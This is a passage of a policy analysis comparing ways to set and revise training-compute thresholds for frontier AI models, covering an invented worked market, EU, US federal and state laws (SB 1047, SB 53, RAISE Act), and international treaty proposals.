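Here L(t) is the largest training run known at time t, and k is a fixed fraction. Erben and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, use one tenth as an example of k. With Grok 4's training run as the largest known, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the number Erben and colleagues recommend.

Under a top-N rule, the regulator chooses N and sets the threshold at the training compute of the N-th largest model. Erben and colleagues suggest basing N on a study of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a similar rule to label "frontier" models, with N set at 10, up from 5 in its earlier definition. On the mid-2025 estimates, raising N from 5 to 10 would lower the threshold only from 5.2 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25, because many models were trained with similar amounts of compute.

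The remaining rule lowers the threshold with measured efficiency, using the drift formula T(t) = T0 / g^t.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that four developers each release one model a year for three years. Developer A always trains the largest model, and its runs grow 4.5-fold a year. B uses a quarter as much compute as A, and C a twentieth. D is a small company that uses the same amount every year. Algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone. These are the invented amounts of training compute, in FLOP:

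| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| B | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| C | 4 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| D | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

A's first model is called A1, its second A2, and so on. All the models stay on the market, and each year's threshold applies to both old and new models. The fixed number starts at 10^25, and the regulator raises it to 10^26 at the start of year 3. The relative threshold is one tenth of the largest run, N is three, and the efficiency rule starts at 10^25. The next table gives each threshold and the models it covers.

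| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, raised once | 10^25: A1, B1 | 10^25: A1, B1, A2, B2, C2 | 10^26: A2, A3, B3 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 8 × 10^24: A1, B1 | 3.6 × 10^25: A1, A2, B2 | 1.6 × 10^26: A2, A3, B3 |
| Top three | 4 × 10^24: A1, B1, C1 | 8 × 10^25: A1, A2, B2 | 3.6 × 10^26: A2, A3, B3 |
| Lowered with efficiency | 10^25: A1, B1 | 3.3 × 10^24: A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2 | 1.1 × 10^24: all twelve |

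By year 3, the fixed, relative and top-three rules cover the same models. In a market this orderly, the choice among them hardly matters, provided the regulator reviews the fixed number on time. If the threshold had stayed at 10^25, it would have covered eight of the twelve models.

None of the three rules covers C3 in year 3. Relative to year 1, C3 has an effective compute of 7.3 × 10^26, about nine times that of A1, the most advanced model that year, which every rule covered. If A1 needed testing because of what it could do, C3 needs it more.

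Ranking models by compute also favours older ones. If N were four, the extra model in year 3 would be B2, even though C3 has 2.7 times as much effective compute.

The efficiency rule covers C3 as well as D3, whose effective compute of 1.8 × 10^25 is above the original threshold. But it also covers C1, D1 and D2, which never reached an effective compute of 10^25. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with the threshold for the year of its training, which would cover exactly the nine models that reached 10^25. It would still have to supervise three times as many models as under the other rules.

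The efficiency rule also needs a good estimate of g. If the true factor is 3 but the regulator uses 6, the threshold in year 3 is 2.8 × 10^23 instead of 1.1 × 10^24, a fourfold error after two years. Published estimates of g differ by much more than a factor of two.

### Forecasts for fixed and relative thresholds

Real markets have many more models. The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2025 forecast compares how many would exceed fixed and relative thresholds. Its researchers started with Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 and modelled how future releases would be distributed by training compute. They then counted the models above each threshold up to 2028:

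| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 models a year | 6 to 35 |

Under the fixed thresholds, unlike the relative one, each year adds more models than the last.

Epoch AI instead projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they have been in the past. In its median scenario, the annual number of notable models trained with more than one tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 by 2030. That implies about seven in 2026, half as many as in the other forecast.

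Epoch AI's scenarios also suggest that a relative threshold keeps the number of covered models low but doesn't make it easy to predict. For 2030, the scenarios project 3 to 56 models near the largest run, a factor of about 19, and 61 to 528 models above 10^26, a factor of about 9. A regulator could still plan more easily for up to 56 models than for up to 528.

Little data is available yet to test these forecasts, because Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and the list has 33 such models a little over two years later, or about 15 a year. To reach the median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 38 a year from mid-2025 on. For 10^26, they would have to go from three known models to 81, or about 22 a year.

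There is enough hardware for such an increase. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU's threshold. Companies may well use the capacity for experiments or a few much larger models instead.

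The relative forecast fits the early evidence fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that five models released from February 2025, when Grok-3 came out, to July, when Grok 4 did, used more than one tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Another four models have no estimate but might also have exceeded that level. Five to nine models in about five months is compatible with the forecast of 14 to 16 a year, but the period is too short to support a stronger conclusion.

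### Can a company know its duties in advance?

A fixed number gives companies the most certainty, since they can compare their planned compute with a published figure. Advance notice can largely remove the risk that the threshold changes during a training run, which typically takes two to six months.

Under a relative threshold, a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for a 90-day training run, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would rise from 5 × 10^25 to about 4.7 × 10^26. Companies whose models fell below the new threshold would no longer have to comply, even if they had spent months preparing.

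Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models instead of a single run. One measure of that trend is the median of the five largest runs. On Epoch AI's estimates, the release of Grok-3 increased the size of the largest known run ninefold but left the median at 3.8 × 10^25. By July 2025, further releases had raised the median to 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that depended on the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

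A delay between calculating the threshold and applying it would help more. The regulator could calculate the threshold from the training runs known on 1 January, publish it, and apply it from 1 July. Companies would have six months' notice, although the threshold would always be somewhat out of date.

The top-N rule is the least predictable if it applies directly, because a company would have to know its model's rank, which can change whenever a competitor releases a model. The rule works better as a way for a regulator to choose a fixed threshold. In the invented market, any threshold between 9 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26 would separate the top three models from the rest in year 3, so the regulator could announce 10^26. Real rankings are more crowded, so a round number would rarely cover exactly the intended number of models.

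The efficiency rule is predictable if the regulator publishes g in advance. However, it lowers the threshold, so companies can acquire new duties for models they have already released. They can plan for this only if the regulator doesn't keep changing its estimate of g.

### Secret figures and gaming

All four rules depend on companies' own figures. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Cloud companies' billing records can already help, but they don't cover developers that train on their own chips. Mechanisms built into chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread.

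Under a relative threshold, one company's figure can change the duties of all the others, whereas a false report under a fixed threshold affects only the model concerned. If A kept A3 secret in the invented market, the largest known run would be B3, and the threshold would fall from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.1 × 10^25. It would then cover B2 and C3, which belong to A's competitors. If A instead claimed to have used 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and only A3 would remain covered. Erben and colleagues note that companies could make strategic disclosures without deploying the capabilities they disclose.

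A relative threshold could reveal confidential figures that the European Commission receives through notifications. If the law set the threshold at one tenth of the compute used for the largest training run, anyone could multiply it by ten to find that run's compute. The Commission must already protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk under Article 52, and it would face the same problem if it published a precise threshold. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure but still reveal the run's approximate size.

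A top-N rule reveals less, but companies can manipulate the count. Company A could release three versions of A3 and fill all three places, which would free B3 from the extra duties. To prevent this, the regulator could count each large training run once, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. Counting this way may become harder because, as Erben and colleagues note, frequent updates blur the difference between a new model and a modified one.

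Developers can easily keep a model below a fixed threshold, and if the review date is predictable, they can time a project around an expected change. They can also exploit the way regulators count compute for models assembled from others. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, for practicality. A developer could then combine ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and report 9 × 10^24, although it had used 9 × 10^25 in total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but found no evidence that such combinations were an efficient way to train or would become common.

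The efficiency rule gives developers a reason to keep good methods secret, because published progress would lower the threshold for everyone. They already have strong commercial reasons for secrecy, so the rule might not change their behaviour much. But secrecy makes g harder to measure, and the developers with the best evidence would have a stake in the result.

### Older models that are still dangerous

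When a threshold rises, older models fall below it without becoming any safer. In the invented market, every rule covers A1 in year 1, but by year 3 only the efficiency rule still does. Under the other rules, A could then publish A1's parameters without the duties that applied when the model was new.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would similarly exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues think such models probably don't pose systemic risks, which is a reasonable basis for excluding them. But their judgement is about models from 2023 and 2024, and an automatic rule would exclude later generations whether or not the same was true of them.

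A law could keep a model's classification in place until the regulator decides to end it. Under the one-tenth rule, the regulator would then supervise six models in year 3 (A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 and B3) instead of three. The extra work should be modest, because the regulator would already have examined the older models. The burden would fall more on companies, which would have to keep meeting the duties for models that earn them less and less.

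Keeping the classification doesn't solve the problem of new models with old capabilities. C3 exceeds A1's effective compute but never crosses the relative threshold. To cover it, a regulator would have to use the efficiency rule, designate the model individually, or rely on an assessment of its capabilities.

### Why a formula still needs an override

The invented market shows why Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to override even an automatic threshold. None of the four calculations would change if tests showed that A3 was harmless and C3 was dangerous, or if society became better at defending itself against misuse.

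Heim and Koessler also want regulators to check the threshold often. For the 2023 American executive order, they suggested checks at least every couple of months, about three times as often as the reviews Erben and colleagues propose. Frequent checks are useful even if most leave the threshold unchanged.

In the EU, an override would be slow if it required another delegated act. Erben and colleagues mention emergency procedures for unexpected breakthroughs, but Article 51(3) doesn't provide a faster procedure. Designating individual models would be more practical for responding to a sudden danger, while the override could correct a formula that had gone wrong more generally.

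An override also brings back some of the lobbying and uncertainty that a formula is meant to avoid. A law could limit this by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and give notice before it departs from the formula. Even with an override, a formula has an advantage over the current arrangement because the threshold keeps being updated if officials are too busy to act.

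## How have American laws delegated the same decision?

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, but have disagreed about who should be able to change it. A 2023 executive order gave that power to a cabinet member. A 2024 California bill would have given it to a state agency, subject to approval by a board of experts. The laws California and New York have since passed leave the decision to the legislature and require an agency to advise it every year. So far nobody has changed the threshold under any of them.

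### The federal order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions that would trigger these duties and update them "as needed on a regular basis", according to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

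Until the Secretary defined the conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was low enough to cover ESM3, a protein-design model that the EU could classify as a systemic risk only by designating it individually.

The Secretary's power was broader than the European Commission's. "Technical conditions" did not have to mean compute, so the Secretary could have replaced the threshold with another kind of test. The order also set no deadline, required no advice from outside the government and gave Congress no vote. It described the models it targeted by their dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But it did not specify whether the threshold should fall as models needed less compute to gain those abilities, or rise as the most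 advanced models used more.

The Commerce Department never replaced the interim numbers. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26 for models, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had little reason to replace the general threshold quickly, since no model is known to have crossed 10^26 before Grok-3 in February 2025.

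### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Under *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from 1 January 2027. It would have had to issue regulations by that date and every year afterwards. If it missed the first deadline, 10^26 would have continued to apply until it acted.

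The agency's regulations, including any that changed the threshold, would have needed approval from a new Board of Frontier Models, which the law blog Inside Global Tech describes as a nine-member group of AI and safety experts. The board could therefore have blocked a new threshold, whereas experts in the EU can only advise the Commission. An earlier version of the bill gave the power to update the threshold to a Frontier Model Division under the board, according to *SB 1047*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

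The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the agency could not change the $100 million figure. A model had to exceed both this cost threshold and the compute threshold to be covered. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have brought in any more models. In practice, the agency could have changed which models were covered only by raising the compute threshold.

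The cost test would also have become less strict automatically. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the $100 million that bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028, even before the bill's yearly adjustment for inflation. That is a fourfold rise in four years, while the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold every year. But Heim and Koessler's price is optimistic. At twice that price, $100 million would have bought 7 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and the agency would have had a little room to lower the compute threshold.

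Newsom wrote in the veto message, quoted in the committee's later analysis, *SB 53*, that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", although the bill already required yearly updates. Newsom also called for an approach based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, so he may have objected more to the evidence behind the bill than to how often the state would revise it.

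After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts. In its draft report of March 2025, the group called for thresholds that are "readily updated to avoid ossification" (quoted by the law firm BCLP in *From Veto to Victory*). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, agreed in its comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

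### SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and other later training, but drops the cost test. A developer that crosses the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

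The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) reports that earlier drafts of the bill gave California's Attorney General the power to change its definitions by regulation. To address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, according to the committee's analysis of 11 September 2025. The Attorney General is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the earlier drafts would have let the official who enforces the law also decide whom it covered.

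The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the yearly review as a response to the risk that more developers will cross a fixed threshold over time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also gives the department a clearer goal than the AI Act gives the Commission. The definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which normally means raising the threshold as training runs grow. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem to future legislation.

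When it makes its recommendations, the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify that it applies

The last three factors favour a fixed amount of compute over a relative threshold or a benchmark score.

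The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, where consistent with SB 53's purposes. The most obvious federal model was the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, but Trump had revoked that order eight months before SB 53 became law.

The first review is under way. On its page about the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions it must review and said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026. As of August, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, did not list a completed report.

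On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps" on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If those standards use SB 53's definition of a frontier model, it will matter more to developers whether the threshold is right.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original bill's threshold, like SB 1047's, combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

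The amendments brought New York's definition of a frontier model into line with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). They kept the threshold at 10^26 but removed the cost test, which was the only part of the definition that would have adjusted to cheaper computing without a new decision.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. From 1 January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes any "recommended updates to this article" (New York State Senate, 2026). The act does not list factors the office should consider or experts it should consult about the threshold.

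The office may also adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this authority as broad, but it probably does not extend to the threshold, which is set in the statute. The office could therefore require more of developers above the threshold without changing the threshold.

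It might still influence which models the act covers by deciding how to count compute. The act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generating synthetic training data. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, on data that took another 2 × 10^25 to generate, would be above the threshold only if both counted.

### The four instruments compared

| Instrument | Number (operations) | Who may change it | Experts consulted | Required frequency | Legislative check | Changes so far |
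|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Secretary of Commerce | Four senior officials, no outside experts required | "As needed on a regular basis" | None in the order | None before revocation |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost above $100 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Nine-member board, which had to approve | Yearly | None in the bill | Never took effect |
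| SB 53 (2025, in force) | 10^26 | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Academics, industry, open-source community, government bodies | Yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027 | Any change needs a new law | None |
| RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026, in force from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | Legislature, advised by an office in the Department of Financial Services | None named | Yearly report from 2028 | Any change needs a new law | Number unchanged, cost test removed in 2026 |

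Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, with rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

### Setting the number or recommending it

The Commission can change the threshold at any time, with no deadline for doing so. California's Department of Technology has a deadline but can't change the threshold itself. SB 1047 would have given its agency both the power to change the threshold and a deadline. An update isn't guaranteed under any of these arrangements, because the old threshold stays in force if nobody acts.

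Under SB 53, changing the threshold takes a majority in both houses of the legislature and normally the governor's signature. Companies that oppose a change can lobby at each stage, and legislators can attach other changes to the bill. But the department's recommendations at least make inaction more visible. If the department reports that 10^26 is out of date, legislators will have to decide whether to ignore advice they asked for, whereas the Commission can put off its decision without publishing any assessment.

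An adviser can also propose changes that an agency with a narrow power could not make itself. SB 1047's agency could have changed the compute numbers but not the cost test. The Department of Technology can recommend a different kind of definition or a change to the $500 million revenue test, and the legislature can adopt it. But the department usually oversees the state's information technology projects, so it may depend heavily on outside experts for advice on AI training.

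California's process could be slow. New state laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a threshold that the legislature approved during 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If the recommendation reflected the evidence available when comments closed, and the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, the new threshold would be about 13 times too low to keep pace with them. The department could reduce the error by using later evidence or by recommending a number for 2028 instead of 2026.

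New York's experience suggests that the legislative procedure itself can be quick. Senators introduced the RAISE amendments on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed the final version 78 days later, on 27 March. A delegated act in the EU would probably take at least eight months. But Hochul and the legislators had already agreed on the changes, and a dispute over which companies the law should cover could last much longer.

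A threshold that is too low does less harm in these states than in the EU. Small developers that cross it have relatively light duties, and the revenue test limits the heavier ones to large companies. A threshold that is too high is harder to correct, because neither state's agency can designate a dangerous model below it.

The case for recommendations is stronger if the state still needs to learn which models are dangerous. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies by making companies disclose how they manage risks. Legislators can use those disclosures when they set a threshold. But the law requires no disclosures from a company whose models all fall below 10^26, so the evidence will be weakest for the models that a lower threshold would newly cover.

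### Delegation by executive order

Biden gave the Commerce Department its power by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked the order in the same way less than fifteen months later. The revocation ended both the threshold and the instruction to update it. But if the European Parliament or the Council revoked the Commission's power, the existing threshold would stay in force.

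Even a completed Commerce Department rule might not have lasted. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review every regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). A statute offers better protection because repealing it normally takes another vote of the legislature. That protection matters for a threshold that needs regular updates, because the officials responsible have to remain in place long enough to make them.

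An executive order has much less effect on state thresholds. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. In October 2026, Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* still gave 10^26 as the threshold in both New York and California. Congress could override the state laws with a federal statute, and SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law preempts it.

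SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all use a phrase from Biden's order, "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". In the order, which is no longer in force, that was an interim figure for the Commerce Department to replace, but changing it in California or New York now takes a new law.

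## Which treaty proposals let an expert body revise the threshold?

International limits on training compute exist only as proposals, which Ansari described in April 2026 as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Two would let experts change the threshold. One gives this power to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Under the other, a draft agreement from MIRI, the chief technical official could change a limit immediately, but the change would last only thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed. An older draft leaves the threshold to yearly meetings of governments until they create an agency to take over. None of the three includes a rule for setting a new threshold based on a finding about capability.

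Changing the threshold matters more under the treaty proposals than in EU or American law. Several of the proposals ban training any model above the threshold, so whoever sets it decides what other countries may build. By contrast, a company that crosses the EU's threshold has to test its model and report on it.

### Changing a treaty without a new ratification

By default, an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and in many countries acceptance requires a vote in parliament. If the treaty's main text sets the threshold, a reluctant parliament can keep its country on the old one for years.

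Treaties usually put technical details in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. When states ratify the procedure for changing the annex, they consent in advance to the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Under Article XV of the convention, a single vote against an amendment to the main text defeats it. Technical changes to an annex, such as the one listing controlled chemicals, need no ratification. Once the convention's executive council recommends a change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days, and it applies to every member 180 days after that. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. The council has 90 days to consider a proposal,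 so even an uncontested change can take about a year.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a similar procedure for tightening its limits on harmful chemicals, and these limits matter a great deal to industry. If governments can't agree unanimously, they can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member after six months, including those that voted against them. Panels of experts assess the science at least every four years, but only governments vote on the limits.

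### Yearly reviews by governments

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that states regulate AI systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and ban those above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP.

The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The draft notes that dangerous systems will need less compute over time as algorithms, prompting methods and other techniques improve, which implies that the cap would fall. But it does not specify who may propose a new cap, what evidence they need or how the states would vote. The default rule for amendments would probably apply, which would let a state refuse the new cap.

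The draft also commits states to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would then be responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban entirely if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence itself. This is awkward because the agency would be judging the safety of its own research. The negotiations might also fail, leaving only the yearly meetings.

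According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit everyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Hundreds of existing models are above the lower threshold, and many companies make them today. The treaty would set up an international commission, but the paper does not describe how either threshold would change.

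### Safety institutes that set the number

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend does not set an initial compute threshold. AI safety institutes would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. They could also add measures other than compute to the threshold. They would test models above the threshold during development, at intervals they approve. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its developer paused work on it.

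The power to halt a model is separate from the power to change the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10^24 FLOP and the institutes found a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous. They could have that model paused without changing the threshold, but a similar model from another company could continue until they had tested it too. If they found a danger in a model just below the threshold, they would need to lower the threshold before they could require tests of similar models.

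The proposal is a list of recommendations rather than a treaty text, and it does not specify what would matter most in a dispute: whether the institutes need a majority or unanimity, whether a government could overrule its own institute, and how soon a new threshold would apply. It also leaves enforcement to the member states, so a government that disagreed with a finding could break the treaty by not enforcing the pause.

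### A technical body under two vetoes

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires prior approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Companies could keep using models that predate the agreement but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute would ideally limit capabilities directly. It chose to limit compute because, by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so it set the limit well below the compute used to train today's largest models, at a training cost of about a million dollars, and expects negotiators to revise it.

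A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day and answer to an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could recall them at any time. Normally, the Director-General would propose a new threshold, and either Council member could veto it. If a delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. The wording would also allow an emergency increase, perhaps because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members, though Scher and colleagues seem mainly concerned with reductions.

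The technical body would get its evidence by testing models that developers had trained within the limits. Under Article XIII, these tests "will inform whether the thresholds" need to change. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give the body access to its training code and data, and copies of the model on request. The body could then see how much capability each amount of compute produced, and whether some progress continued despite the agreement's restrictions on AI research.

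Other member states would have little influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council alone would decide, even on amendments to the main text. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its larger clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Because a new threshold could apply immediately, a state that left in protest would still have to comply with it for a year.

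The United States or China could also tighten the limit on its own, though raising it requires both to agree. Every training run above 10^22 needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so if one side refused every request, the effective limit for all members would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 without any decision by the Council.

### The 2026 proposals

Two papers from 2026 build on MIRI's draft. *The Closing Window* uses it as the model for a regime that governments could adopt if they concluded that further AI development was too dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when such a regime should relax its limit, assuming an agreement between China and NATO members.

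None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed has specific criteria for when it should end. Finke recommends keeping the restrictions for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would then set the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. The limit would rise in steps as developers or researchers met those conditions, so the organisation would not choose the new limit itself. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could build such a data centre and catch up while a member was still waiting to withdraw.

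### How the revision clauses compare

| Proposal | Who proposes a change | On what evidence | Who decides | Can a state refuse? | How fast does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, before an agency exists | Not specified | Progress in AI, including better algorithms | Member states, with no voting rule | Probably | Not specified, but reviews are at least yearly |
| Miotti and Wasil, with an agency | The agency | Specified only for lifting the ban | The agency | Only by withdrawing, with 6 months' notice | Not specified |
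| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes | Not specified | Safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues, normal change | Director-General | Tests of models trained within the limits | Technical body, subject to veto | The US and China can, others only by withdrawing, with 12 months' notice | No fixed period |
| Scher and colleagues, urgent change | Director-General | A security risk from waiting | Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China together | As for a normal change | Immediately |
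| Finke | A new organisation, which sets conditions | Whether AI development can proceed safely | The organisation sets the conditions for an increase | By withdrawing, with 4 months' notice | After a fixed period, then in steps |

Of these proposals, only the MIRI draft explicitly makes capability tests a basis for revising the threshold, and even then the Director-General could leave it unchanged after alarming results. Scholefield and colleagues connect tests to the threshold indirectly, by having the same institutes test models and set the threshold. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires states to hold a review, but doesn't require any assessment of what current models can do.

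Some other proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' survey include capability or risk in the threshold. Cass-Beggs and others would allow only an international laboratory to develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. The campaign group PauseAI combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with other criteria, including whether developers expect a model to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI concedes this capability criterion may be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict.

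### Should experts make the decision?

Those who want experts to set the threshold argue first that it will have to change, because a fixed limit allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. MIRI's draft would restrict research into such improvements, and if that worked, the number could stay fixed for longer. But Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop. Their initial number is also a guess, so it may need correcting even if training methods stop improving.

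The argument also depends on governments being too slow to make these corrections. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a limit meant to hold capability constant would be three times too high by the next yearly review, or 27 times too high by the next conference if conferences are held every three years. After thirty days it would be only about 10% too high. A procedure like the one for chemical weapons would be no faster than a yearly meeting if each step took the maximum time.

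However, treaties are slow to change mainly because they have many members. Under MIRI's draft, the threshold depends on two governments, which could presumably agree to lower it within days if both wanted to. If they disagreed, the emergency power would give them only a month to reach agreement. An expert who can act immediately is therefore most useful when a danger appears suddenly and the governments need time to understand it, rather than when they understand it but disagree about what to do.

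#### Unequal access to the evidence

Experts also need to know more than the governments they would replace. They probably do know more about AI capabilities in general, but they need access to a particular model to judge it. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so most institutes in a network would help set the threshold without seeing the best evidence for it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes recognise each other's results. That could work between allies, but rivals would have to accept a competitor's assessment of its own companies' models.

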